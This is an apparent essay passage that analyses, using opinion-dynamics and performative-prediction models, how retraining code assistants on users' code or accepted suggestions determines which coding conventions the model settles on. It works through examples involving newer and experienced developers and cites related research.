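Most of this mathematics is older than code assistants. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, the members of a group repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's, including their own. Under mild conditions they reach a consensus. Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues (2015) show in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks* that a member's weight in that consensus is proportional to cᵢ/(1 − xᵢ), where xᵢ is the weight the member gives their own current opinion and cᵢ is their centrality, roughly how much the others listen to them. Among equally central members, those who give their own opinions more weight therefore have more influence on the consensus.

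DeGroot's members have no lasting habits, so they end up agreeing completely, and developers probably don't. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, kept the averaging but let initial conditions go on pulling at every step. In the version that researchers now commonly use, each person has an individual susceptibility λᵢ, and

yᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ)yᵢ(0),

where yᵢ is the person's opinion and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Now add the assistant to the group. It has no initial opinion to defend (λ = 1) and listens to each user in proportion to that user's data. Each user listens only to the assistant, with λᵢ = sᵢ. The equilibrium of this network is the stable point θ*, together with the 44% and 76% that the two groups end up writing. As in any Friedkin–Johnsen network, the disagreement lasts, though it shrinks here from 60 percentage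 points to 32.

This makes results about stubborn people relevant. Abebe and colleagues studied how to set people's resistance to persuasion to maximize or minimize the sum of their opinions. They proved that there is always an optimal choice that gives each person either the lowest or the highest resistance allowed. A follow-up paper, *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search* (2020), reports that making the person with the lowest opinion completely resistant and everyone else completely compliant gives the lowest sum.

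Developers who care about a convention therefore have a reason to reject suggestions that break it, beyond keeping their own code tidy. If newer developers lowered their susceptibility from 0.6 to 0.2, the model would settle at 0.50 instead of 0.60, and experienced developers would see fewer annotations suggested. Few people seem likely to do this deliberately, since one user among millions has almost no effect. A large employer with a strict style guide could shift the stable point without intending to.

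The hub has the most influence in such a network. Abebe and colleagues describe a star-shaped network in which nearly everyone holds an opinion close to 0, but the person in the middle is inclined toward 1. If that person becomes fully resistant to others' opinions and nothing else changes, everyone ends up close to 1. The corresponding step for a company is to stop retraining on users' code, or to train toward a style of its own. Its users would then drift toward the company's choice, and their preferences would have no effect on the model.

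In DeGroot's model, if just one member never changes their opinion and everyone hears that member, directly or through others, the whole group eventually adopts that opinion. Full resistance has much less effect here, because the other group's habits continue to influence the model. With s = 0, experienced developers would bring the model to about 0.63, only slightly above the 0.60 they get with s = 0.2.

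The hub picture also leaves out the influence that developers have on each other through code review and shared repositories. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to a DeGroot network, in which people listen both to the AI and to their peers. Each person's influence then depends on the network as well as on how much they rely on the AI. Without the links between peers, the paper's formula again gives more influence to people who rely less on the AI. With those links, a large and close-knit group can reinforce its own views before the AI learns from them. The paper studies how close the group gets to the truth, and finds that fast retraining makes it harder to choose training weights that help across a wide range of networks. That finding has no direct counterpart here because there is no true answer about type annotations, but developers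 still influence each other through similar networks. A senior developer who reviews everyone's code influences the training data through other people's files, and the weight w(1 − s) would understate that influence.

### How much depends on the mixing rule

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has a good empirical record, which *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites as a reason to prefer it. But that record concerns people influencing people, and developers may or may not respond to an assistant in the same way. The rule also assumes that the response is linear, that susceptibility doesn't depend on how far the suggestion is from the user's habit, and that the habit stays fixed. Any of these assumptions could fail.

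Linearity matters little, at least in the running example. A common alternative is to mix log-odds instead of percentages, which makes it harder to push anyone all the way to 0% or 100%. With the same baselines and susceptibilities, mixing log-odds gives a stable point of 0.59 instead of 0.60.

The distance between the model and users' habits matters more. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a recommendation moves users' opinions only if they click on it. If developers likewise accept fewer suggestions when those suggestions are further from their habits, their susceptibility falls as the model moves away from them, and their weight in setting the stable point rises. The formula for θ* still holds at any stable point, but it must use users' susceptibilities at that point. Suppose that each group's susceptibility is its old value multiplied by 1 − d, where d is the distance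 between the model and the group's baseline. The model then settles at about 0.55, which halves the experienced developers' advantage, because newer developers are further from the model and have become more resistant to it.

If the same response is abrupt, the model may never settle. In "bounded-confidence" models of opinion, people ignore any view that is too far from their own. Suppose each group ignores the assistant whenever it is more than 33 percentage points from the group's baseline. The first round of retraining takes the model to 56%, and newer developers stop listening. Their code goes back to 20%, which pulls the next model down to about 48%. They then start listening again, and the model rises. It ends up alternating between 47.5% and 55%. Real users would not all give up at the same threshold, so smoother behavior is more plausible, but the example shows that users can effectively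 steer an assistant by ignoring it.

Susceptibility may also depend on the habit itself. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete-Time Polar Opinion Dynamics with Susceptibility*, study people who are harder to influence the closer their opinion is to one end of the scale, and easier the closer it is to the other. Coding conventions could easily work this way. A developer who annotates every function probably does so on principle, whereas one who rarely does may not have bothered, and would accept an annotation the assistant supplied. Even if experience had no effect on susceptibility, this would produce the negative covariance between susceptibility and preference that moves the model above the average.

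The most doubtful assumption is that baselines are fixed. Habits change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, but this does little harm to the result. Hardt proves that if the model-independent part and the feedback eventually settle down, the model converges to the value that their final levels imply. The harm is greater if the assistant itself changes the habits, as opinionated writing assistants seem to have changed people's attitudes. A developer who sees annotations every day may come to prefer them. Resistant users get their weight from the pull back to their baseline, and that pull weakens if the baseline follows the assistant.

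Existing data on such loops can't show whether users' baselines have changed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions, and takes this as evidence that language models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs. But diversity also falls in the running example, where the gap between the groups shrinks by almost half and nobody's baseline changes. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to take the assistant away for a while and see whether people return to their old habits. A drop in diversity also wouldn't show whose preferences prevailed. Models of recommender systems often can't show this either, because they give everyone the same susceptibility, which makes all users count equally if they supply equal amounts of data. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023), for example,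 lets users differ only in their initial bias.

Finally, the example reduces the assistant to one number, whereas a real one reads the file around the cursor, so it can suggest annotations in files that already have many and leave them out of files that have none. Hardt's analysis treats each input separately, and the example can do the same if wᵢ is user i's share of the data from each kind of file. Since files full of annotations mostly come from developers who like them, the two groups compete much less there. They compete most in a new, empty file, where the assistant has little context and a newer developer is perhaps least likely to have a firm idea of what to write.

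## When users respond to the assistant without a pull back to their own habits

Under the mixing rule, a developer who writes more comments than the assistant does will write fewer once it is running, because the assistant's habit partly replaces the developer's. But people also change their code to get more out of an assistant. A developer may describe a function in a comment so that the assistant will write it, and go on commenting everywhere else as before. This response adds to the developer's baseline without reducing it. Much of the theory of performative prediction assumes this kind of response, under which different users set the stable point.

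### The additive rule

Let θ now be the average number of comments per function in the code that the model writes. While the model is running, group i's code has an average of

bᵢ + εᵢθ

comments per function, where bᵢ is the group's baseline and εᵢ its sensitivity. This makes sense if a model trained on heavily commented code also makes better use of comments, so that writing them pays off more.

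Li and colleagues derive the same form from a trade-off. A user who would otherwise produce x chooses x̂ to maximize θx̂ − (x̂ − x)²/(2ε). The first term is what the user gains from the model, and the second is the effort of changing. The best choice is x̂ = x + εθ, so ε is large for users who find it easy to change. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022) describes such distributions as common in the field. Part of their appeal is mathematical. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that they help to make finding the performative optimum a convex problem, which is much easier to solve, but this isn't evidence that developers behave this way.

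Under squared error, pooled retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = Σwᵢbᵢ + (Σwᵢεᵢ)θₜ, and the stable point is

θ* = Σwᵢbᵢ / (1 − Σwᵢεᵢ).

The numerator no longer contains the factor 1 − sᵢ, which gave resistant users more weight under the mixing rule. Each group's baseline now counts in proportion to the group's data weight, which is the group's size if every user supplies the same amount of data.

Suppose newer and experienced developers supply equal amounts of the retraining data. Unaided, newer developers write 0.2 comments per function and experienced developers write 0.4, an average of 0.3. Their sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. The stable point is 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is higher than either group's baseline. The mixing rule cannot produce a stable point above both baselines because it always settles on a weighted average of them (0.36 with these numbers).

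At the stable point, newer developers write 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 comments per function and experienced developers write 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. These are increases of 0.48 and 0.12, so newer developers, the more responsive group, account for 80% of the total increase.

This supports the common guess only in a limited sense. The loop doubles the average baseline, mostly because newer developers are responsive, but their baselines count no more toward that average than the other group's. If the two groups exchanged baselines, the stable point would still be 0.6. If either group came to want 0.1 more comments per function, the stable point would rise by 0.1.

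The groups have an equal say because of retraining, and they would lose it if the company aimed for the performative optimum instead. *PROFL* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for that optimum when groups respond differently, because the stable point can be far from it. In the example, with the random variation in the data held fixed, the optimum is about 0.53, and it falls to about 0.35 if the groups exchange baselines. Newer developers' code follows any change in the model, so the company reduces the error by fitting the model to the experienced developers.

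The additive rule also needs a natural zero, such as "no comments". A choice between two conventions, such as tabs and spaces, has no natural zero, so the rule would push the model toward whichever one θ happened to count. The rule therefore suits things that users can do more or less of for the assistant's benefit, but it suits matters of taste poorly.

### Do developers write for the assistant?

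Users do adapt to the assistant, and vendors encourage it. GitHub (2024) told Copilot users to write specific comments and to choose meaningful names for functions and variables, because the assistant cannot infer what a function called "foo" is for.

*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023) asked programmers how they got the best output. The most common answer, given 99 times, was to explain clearly in comments what the code should do. Programmers also mentioned writing extra code as context 36 times, and following common conventions or choosing good names 24 times. They reported having no strategy 44 times. The survey recruited people from GitHub projects related to AI assistants, so it probably overstates how much effort the average user makes.

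*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) has more direct evidence, from 21 programmers who worked with Copilot and then labeled recordings of their own sessions. They made 59 attempts at what the study calls prompt crafting, which meant writing comments, function descriptions, or function and variable names. They ended up accepting a suggestion in 81.3% of these attempts. But they accepted only 10.7% of the suggestions shown while they were still writing the prompt, so they typed most of the prompt text themselves.

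Under the mixing rule, hand-typed code anchored the stable point. Here, users type some of that text in response to the model. A company that removed accepted suggestions from its training data would still be training on text that its assistant had influenced.

Users delete some of the text they write for the assistant. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), 15 participants wrote at least one comment as a prompt. Several said they usually comment after finishing the code but were willing to change that order for Copilot. Many of them then deleted the comments. One explained that the comments were obvious and would only clutter the finished program. If the company trains on finished code, these users' sensitivity is close to zero, however much they write for the assistant. If it trains on the code around the cursor at the moment of a suggestion, as GitHub's terms allow, the comments count fully toward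 their sensitivity.

*Grounded Copilot* also suggests who responds most. Participants preferred comment prompts when exploring an unfamiliar task, and those who knew the programming language well spent more of their time in accelerative use. So newer developers may well have the higher ε for comments. This is only a hint because the study had so few participants, and better models may since have made such comments less necessary.

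Users now write instructions for coding agents in separate files. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found at least one of the two main kinds of agent instruction file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. Hardly anyone would have written these files without agents to read them, so the baseline is about zero and nearly all of the text is a response to the agents.

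About three quarters of projects with instruction files include rules on code conventions and quality. A project that tells its agent to annotate every function is protecting its own habits, which lowers its susceptibility on annotations. The same developers can therefore be highly responsive in one respect and more resistant in another. Some of the instructions are also the assistant's own work. A third of the sets carry a trace of a generator, a tool or shared text, or first appeared in a commit marked as AI-assisted.

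There is less evidence that people restructure the code itself. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, had language models restructure 5,000 Python files and found that the models more often preserved what a file did if it scored well on a measure of readability for humans. That gives developers a reason to tidy their code, but the experiment didn't measure whether they do. GitHub's *Octoverse* reports that TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations, became the most used language on the site in August 2025, and links this to agents' greater reliability in typed languages. If that is right, developers add even the type annotations in the running example partly to help the assistant. But most major web frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript by default, which could explain much of the rise.

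### A group that would run away on its own

Under the mixing rule, susceptibility cannot exceed 1, and a group with a susceptibility of 1 copies the model. An additive response has no such limit. If ε is above 1, each extra comment in the model's code leads the group to add more than one of its own, and a model retrained on that group alone never reaches a stable point.

Less sensitive groups that share the model can hold such a group in place, and Li and colleagues give the condition. In their setting several agents, for example regional servers, each serve a separate population and exchange models until they agree on one. A unique stable point exists, and retraining converges to it, if

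ε_avg < γ/β,

where ε_avg is the average of the populations' sensitivities and γ/β is the familiar ratio of strong convexity to smoothness. The threshold is tight, in that once the average reaches it there are cases in which retraining diverges.

The researchers illustrate this with a simulation of 25 agents in a ring, each exchanging models only with its neighbors. Every population has a baseline of 10, the sensitivities differ, and the loss is squared error, which puts the threshold at 1. The agents converged to the stable point when their average sensitivity was 0.9 and diverged when it was 1.01, 1.05 or 1.1. An agent with a sensitivity of 1.01 also diverged when it retrained alone, outside the ring.

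A stable point can be far from the baseline. At an average sensitivity of 0.9, the stable point in the simulation is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, ten times what any of the populations would produce without a model.

When groups supply unequal amounts of data, the average sensitivity has to be weighted by each group's share. In *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a condition of this kind, with each participant's sensitivity weighted, for a more complicated training problem with two nested levels. In the comments example, suppose newer developers' sensitivity rises to 1.2 while experienced developers' stays at 0.2. The shared model then has a stable point as long as newer developers supply less than 80% of the data. If they supply 50%, the model settles at 1 comment per function. If they supply 75%, it settles at 5, with newer developers writing 6.2 and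 experienced developers 1.4. Presumably, long before comments reached that level, people would stop finding them worth the effort and the straight-line response would no longer hold.

### When the larger group decides

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example in which the more responsive group seems to set the stable point alone. A model accepts applicants, say for a loan, whose score is at least a threshold θ. In both groups the original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants deserve acceptance if their original score is at least 0.5. Applicants can work to raise their scores. Those in group a, 70% of the total, raise theirs by 0.2θ, while those in group b, the other 30%, can raise theirs by only 0.01θ. At each retraining the lender picks the threshold that classifies the most people correctly.

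The right threshold for group a is 0.5 + 0.2θ, and for group b it is 0.5 + 0.01θ. Between the two values, raising the threshold slightly corrects mistakes in group a and causes mistakes in group b at the same rate per head. Group a has more heads, so the lender goes all the way to group a's value. The threshold settles where θ = 0.5 + 0.2θ, at 0.625. (This assumes that applicants start each round from their original scores. The update as printed adds each round's effort to the last, which would drive the threshold up indefinitely.)

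At a threshold of 0.625, the model classifies everyone in group a correctly. Its accuracy for group b is only 0.88, because it rejects deserving applicants who couldn't raise their scores enough. The responsive group may seem to have imposed its threshold on the other.

In this example, the larger group determines the threshold, whether or not it is the responsive one. If we swap the group sizes, so that group a makes up 30% and group b 70%, and keep the same budgets, the lender moves all the way to group b's value instead. The threshold settles where θ = 0.5 + 0.01θ, at about 0.505. Group b's accuracy is now 1 and group a's is about 0.90. Group a, the responsive group, bears all the errors, though its members may not complain, since the errors consist of wrongly accepting applicants.

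The outcome is so lopsided because the lender counts correct decisions, which makes the threshold jump to the majority's value. Squared error would give an average instead. If the lender averaged the two groups' correct thresholds, weighted by size, the result would be about 0.58 with the original sizes and 0.54 after the swap. Group a would supply 98% of the rise above 0.5 in the first case and still 90% in the second, when it is the minority. A code assistant would act like the average if it varied its suggestions in proportion to what it has seen. If it always showed the most likely continuation, it would act more like the lender and suggest what the larger group writes wherever it couldn't tell the groups apart.

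### Telling the two responses apart

Comparing successive releases can reveal how responsive a group is, but not which rule it follows. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) fits an additive response by least squares to data collected under different models, and the slope of the fitted line is ε. Under the mixing rule, that slope is s. A developer who adds comments, with a baseline of 0.2 and ε = 0.5, writes 0.2 + 0.5θ. A developer who drifts toward the assistant, with a baseline of 0.4 and s = 0.5, writes the same amount, so their records would match under every release.

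They differ in what they write with the assistant switched off, which is 0.2 in one case and 0.4 in the other. Once the company knows a group's unaided rate, the observation that decides the matter is what the group does with a model that comments less than that. For a group with an unaided rate of 0.4 and a slope of 0.5, the two rules predict:

| Comments per function in the model's code | Group's rate if it drifts toward suggestions | Group's rate if its response is additive |
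|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With the second model, both rules predict a rise, so finding that developers comment more with an assistant doesn't distinguish between them. The assistant may also have written the extra comments, which some people in the 2023 survey used it for. With the first model, the rules predict opposite changes. The group is drifting if it drops below its unaided rate, and adding something for the assistant's benefit if it rises above that rate.

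Developers may well do both, letting some of their habits slip while writing extra comments as prompts. Group i's average is then (1 − sᵢ)bᵢ + sᵢθ + εᵢθ, and as long as the average of sᵢ + εᵢ is below 1 the model settles at

θ* = Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ / (1 − Σwᵢ(sᵢ + εᵢ)).

The groups' baselines have the same relative weights as under drift alone, so less susceptible users still have more influence per person. The additive part only magnifies the result. A group whose rate rises above its unaided level may therefore still be drifting, and the company would also need the slope to separate s from ε.

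## When only accepted suggestions are used for training

With both drift and prompt-writing, the company trained on everything users wrote, including code they typed by hand. If a company instead trains only on the assistant's suggestions and what users did with them, hand-typed code drops out of the data, and nothing pulls the model back toward anyone's habits. The model tends to settle on a single completion for each situation. Users whose acceptance rates differ most between the possible completions have the most influence over which one it settles on, and a user who accepts everything has no influence.

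### How acceptances become training data

In the simplest method, the company keeps only the accepted suggestions and trains the next model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning also uses the rejections. The model generates different suggestions, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely.

Cursor's Tab model is the clearest first-hand example. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 and a rejected one scores −0.25. Jackson and colleagues give no separate score for a suggestion that the user ignores, but they say the reward discourages showing suggestions that users don't accept, so an ignored one presumably also scores −0.25. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes account of a suggestion's size and of the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

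RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction of Cursor's method in which the editor plugin reports a rejection if the user makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who accepts a suggestion after reading it for eleven seconds has therefore already been recorded as rejecting it. RLinf didn't have enough real users to test this at scale, so its published results come from a language model that graded the completions.

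Explicit rejections can be misleading too. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that when an assistant showed suggestions without delay, 8.7% of rejections came within 0.3 seconds, probably before the developer had read anything.

GitHub no longer relies on acceptance alone. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. For its newest model, described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), it uses acceptances and dismissals to calibrate an automated grader rather than as the reward itself.

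Academic work on code completion has mostly used rewards other than user acceptance. The completion systems listed in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) all learn from reference code, and none learn from live acceptances. The effects of repeatedly retraining on accepted suggestions therefore have to be worked out mostly from theory.

### Why one completion takes over

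Suppose that in some situation the model can suggest several completions, and suggests completion x in a share pₜ(x) of cases. Let wᵢ now be the share of all suggestions that go to user i, and aᵢ(x) the probability that this user accepts x. The average acceptance of x is

A(x) = Σwᵢaᵢ(x).

Accepted copies of x then make up a fraction pₜ(x)A(x) of everything the assistant showed. If the next model reproduces the accepted suggestions exactly, its shares are

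pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x)A(x) / Σ_y pₜ(y)A(y).

The denominator is the same for every completion, so each round multiplies the odds of x against y by A(x)/A(y). After t rounds, the share of x is proportional to p₀(x)A(x)ᵗ. If the acceptance probabilities stay fixed, the share of the completion with the highest average acceptance approaches 1, however small its lead.

Any completion can be a stable point if the model never suggests an alternative, because users can't accept what they aren't shown. But most of these stable points are fragile. If the model occasionally suggests something that users accept more often, that alternative becomes more common until it replaces the original. An assistant that always showed its most likely completion would stick with whatever it started with. Cursor's method avoids this because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, policy gradient training lets the model behave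 randomly and reinforces what turns out well.

Reinforcement learning favors the same completion, the one with the highest A(x). Under the simplified Cursor rule, the average reward for always showing something is Σp(x)(A(x) − 0.25). This weighted average is highest when all the weight is on that completion. Speed is harder to compare because Cursor could complete ten rounds in less than a day, but each reinforcement learning step probably changes the model much less than a complete refit would.

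### Who decides which completion wins

Take two completions, X and Y, that start with equal shares, and suppose newer and experienced developers see equal numbers of suggestions. The acceptance probabilities are invented:

| | Accepts X | Accepts Y | Contribution to A(X) − A(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer developers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.05 |
| Experienced developers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15 |
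| Average | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |

The odds of Y over X grow by a factor of 0.65/0.55 ≈ 1.18 each round and reach about 5.3 to 1 after ten rounds. This happens even though newer developers, who prefer X, supply 71% of the accepted suggestions in the first round.

The last column shows why. A user's effect on the ranking is the difference between their acceptance probabilities, multiplied by the number of suggestions they see. Someone who accepts everything adds the same amount to every completion. This slows the process down, because adding a constant to both averages brings their ratio closer to 1, but it doesn't change which completion wins. Someone who dismisses everything unread has no effect on the ranking either. A developer's general readiness to accept, which Jiang and colleagues found so predictive, is therefore a poor guide to their influence here.

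For X to win, newer developers would need to see more than three quarters of all suggestions or become more selective. If they accepted Y in 50% of cases instead of 80%, its average acceptance would fall to 0.50, below X's 0.55. They would gain influence by accepting less, and a coordinated group could exploit this by accepting only what it wants to promote. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tests this general kind of hostile selection on an image generator and finds that mixing in a limited amount of real data doesn't defend against it.

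A completion can win even when each group slightly prefers another one. If newer developers accept a third completion, Z, with probability 0.88 and experienced developers accept it with probability 0.45, its average acceptance probability is 0.665, which is higher than the average for X or Y.

Users who accept everything do affect whether the assistant shows a suggestion at all. Suppose half the users accept a completion only 10% of the time and the other half always accept it. The average acceptance rate is 55%, well above Cursor's example threshold of 25%. If the assistant can't tell the two groups apart, it keeps showing the completion to both, including the users who reject it 90% of the time. The common guess is closer to the truth on this point, since undemanding users cause the assistant to show more suggestions to others. GitHub reports that some developers found its edit suggestions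 too eager, while others wanted the assistant to jump in immediately and continuously.

This effect may matter a good deal in practice. Cursor's retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming the same number of opportunities, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Much of the improvement seems to have come from holding back suggestions that users would not have accepted.

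### The link to susceptibility

Discrimination between completions is closely related to susceptibility. In the earlier model of matches and conflicts, suppose a user always accepts a suggestion that matches what they had in mind, and accepts a conflicting one with probability s. If the user would write convention A in a fraction b of cases, they accept

- A with probability b + (1 − b)s
- the alternative with probability (1 − b) + bs.

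The difference is (1 − s)(2b − 1). Susceptibility therefore multiplies a user's influence by 1 − s, as it did when the company trained on all the code. Convention A wins if Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ)(bᵢ − ½) is positive, or equivalently, if the stable point under drift is above one half.

In the running example, with susceptibilities of 0.6 for newer developers and 0.2 for experienced ones, the average acceptance rate is 0.76 for A and 0.64 for the alternative. Training only on accepted suggestions therefore moves the model toward 100% A, whereas training on all the code took it to 60%. Newer developers would then use A in 68% of cases, compared with 44% with the model trained on all the code and 20% unaided. Even experienced developers would see more annotations than they want, because on their own they would leave them out in a fifth of cases.

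The equivalence depends on users accepting the suggestions that match. A developer who turns off the assistant has a large influence when the company trains on all code, but none when it trains only on accepted suggestions.

### When users accept whatever is common

The calculation so far assumes that each user's acceptance probabilities stay fixed. But easily influenced users could come to accept whatever the assistant suggests most often, which would give them a larger role in setting the stable point.

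Suppose newer developers have no preference of their own between X and Y, but accept each with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × its current share. Experienced developers still accept X with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.5. If X and Y start with equal shares, Y takes over as before. But if X starts above 80%, newer developers favor it by more than 0.3, which outweighs the experienced developers' preference for Y. X then takes over, even though the experienced developers are the only group with a preference of their own.

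These followers reinforce whichever completion is ahead, so they don't steer the model toward any particular one. They increase the influence of the starting point, and therefore of the people whose code trained the first model.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a stronger version in which users' tastes also shift. In each round, users pick one output from several, the company retrains the model on their picks, and users' preferences move part of the way toward the new model's average output. Without outside data, the model can end up producing only one output, which users have come to prefer, and any possible output can be the one that remains. Any output that starts with a large enough advantage will take over in this way.

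The theorem can apply only when one output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces and users already like its features. Lock-in may also happen from a smaller initial advantage, but the theorem doesn't establish that. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, users' attitudes shifted, which makes it plausible that their tastes in prose could change too. Nobody seems to have measured whether users become more likely to accept a coding convention as the model suggests it more often.

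### When people choose one output from several

Most theory about retraining on human-selected outputs assumes that people see several candidates and must pick one. This describes image generators well. Midjourney, for example, produces four images for a prompt and lets the user choose which to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, gave the basic result. All users share one reward function r(x), and they pick each of K candidates with probability proportional to e^r(x). With many candidates, retraining on the picks gives

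pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x)e^r(x) / E[e^r(x)],

where the average E is over the current model's outputs. This is the accepted-only loop with e^r(x) in place of A(x), and the conclusion is the same. The model converges to the outputs with the highest reward, and if several tie, they keep their original proportions relative to each other.

In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues selected images by how confident a classifier was that they showed an airplane. Within ten rounds of retraining, the model had collapsed onto airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. Although this criterion was designed to favor no class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Acceptance can have similar side effects. If developers accept short suggestions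 more readily, A(x) favors short code even when nobody wants shorter programs.

The results appear to conflict when there are several groups of people who select outputs. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) let tastes vary between people and still find that the output with the highest average utility takes over. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) find that two groups' favorites can both survive.

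The two models treat a person's taste differently. Zhao and colleagues draw the variation in taste separately for each candidate, as if a different person judged each one, so persistent differences between groups average out. Falahati and colleagues let one group's taste govern the whole choice. If the first group makes a fraction q of the choices, the update with many candidates is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x)[q e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q)e^r₂(x)/Z₂],

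where r₁ and r₂ are the groups' rewards and Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over the model's current outputs. Dividing by separate averages means that each group always supplies its full share of the data, even after its favorite has become rare. In the accept-or-reject loop, by contrast, a group that dislikes most suggestions simply accepts fewer of them, and its contribution shrinks.

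Suppose a minority makes 30% of the choices, there are two possible outputs, and each group picks its own favorite more readily than the other output by the same factor. Solving the update for its stable point gives:

| Factor by which each group favors its own choice | Final share of the minority's favorite |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 9 | 25% |
| Very large | Close to 30% |

Strong disagreement therefore protects the minority, but not when the records show only whether each suggestion was accepted or rejected. If each group accepts its favorite output with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the minority's favorite is accepted with average probability 0.34 and the majority's with 0.66. The minority favorite's share then falls from half of the suggestions to 3.5% after five rounds.

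The protection also depends on how many candidates people see. Suppose a minority makes a fraction q of the choices and always picks its favorite when it appears, while the majority never picks it. Once the favorite is rare, it appears among K candidates about K times as often as in a single draw, so each round multiplies its share by about Kq. For a 30% minority, that factor is 0.9 with three candidates and 1.2 with four, so the minority needs at least four candidates to keep its favorite from disappearing. With two candidates, the factor is below 1 for any minority, so the favorite always disappears.

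Minorities therefore have little protection in code editors, where most assistants show one suggestion at a time. *Copilot Arena* (2025), a platform for comparing code models, shows two and lets the developer accept one or neither, but two are still too few for the protection to work.

An experiment by Falahati and colleagues on CIFAR-10 shows how fragile a mix of outputs can be. When two preferences each governed half of the choices, the model kept producing a mix of classes. When one preference governed only 30% of the choices, the entropy of the mix, a measure of its diversity, fell to 0.036. A 70–30 split between two classes would have an entropy of about 0.61, so the minority's class had practically disappeared.

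### Adding outside data, or another filter

Outside data can keep one completion from replacing all the others. In the earlier example, suppose a fixed part of every training round comes from an archive with equal shares of X and Y. Users' narrow preference for Y still gives it a majority, but Y settles at 76% of suggestions instead of 100% if the archive makes up 10% of each round, and at 62% if it makes up 25%.

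Outside data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small errors in measuring people's preferences. Zhao and colleagues prove that without it, a slight change in the rewards can switch the model to a completely different endpoint. For K candidates, they guarantee a single, stable outcome only when outside data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the total, which is 75% for four candidates. Less may well be enough, but they leave open whether the model converges below that level.

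The company can also influence which suggestion wins by filtering suggestions before users see them or acceptances before training. If its filter passes a fraction f(x) of the copies of x, each round multiplies the share of x by f(x)A(x). In the example, a filter that passes 90% of X and 70% of Y would make X win instead of Y, even though users would still accept Y more often when they saw it, because 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 and 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455.

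An earlier paper, *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), reaches a harsher conclusion about an owner who selects outputs first and a public that selects second. Only the favorites they share survive, and if they share none, the public chooses only among the owner's favorites. This strict priority seems to depend on the simplification that the next model exactly matches the owner's selection. When both filters feed directly into training, the product f(x)A(x) allows a strong enough preference among users to outweigh a mild one in the company.

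Finally, a model may learn from another company's accepted suggestions, for instance when they end up in public repositories. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyze two models that train partly on each other's outputs. Adding more human-selected data brings an isolated model closer to its users' preferences. With two models, it can move the model further from those preferences, because the selection also changes the other model, whose outputs then come back as training data. Developers can't detect this influence from their assistant's own acceptance log, since the log doesn't include the other model's users.

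## How much data each user contributes, and who stops contributing

Real users supply different amounts of data, although the newer and experienced developers discussed so far have mostly supplied equal amounts. Users see different numbers of suggestions and accept different shares of them, and some have accounts whose records the company doesn't train on. Others stop using the assistant, perhaps because it no longer suits them.

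### Counting records

Suppose that whenever a user accepts a suggestion, the company saves a sample of the code that the user writes around it, and that the sample is typical of that user's work. A group's data weight is then proportional to

number of users × suggestions seen per user × acceptance rate.

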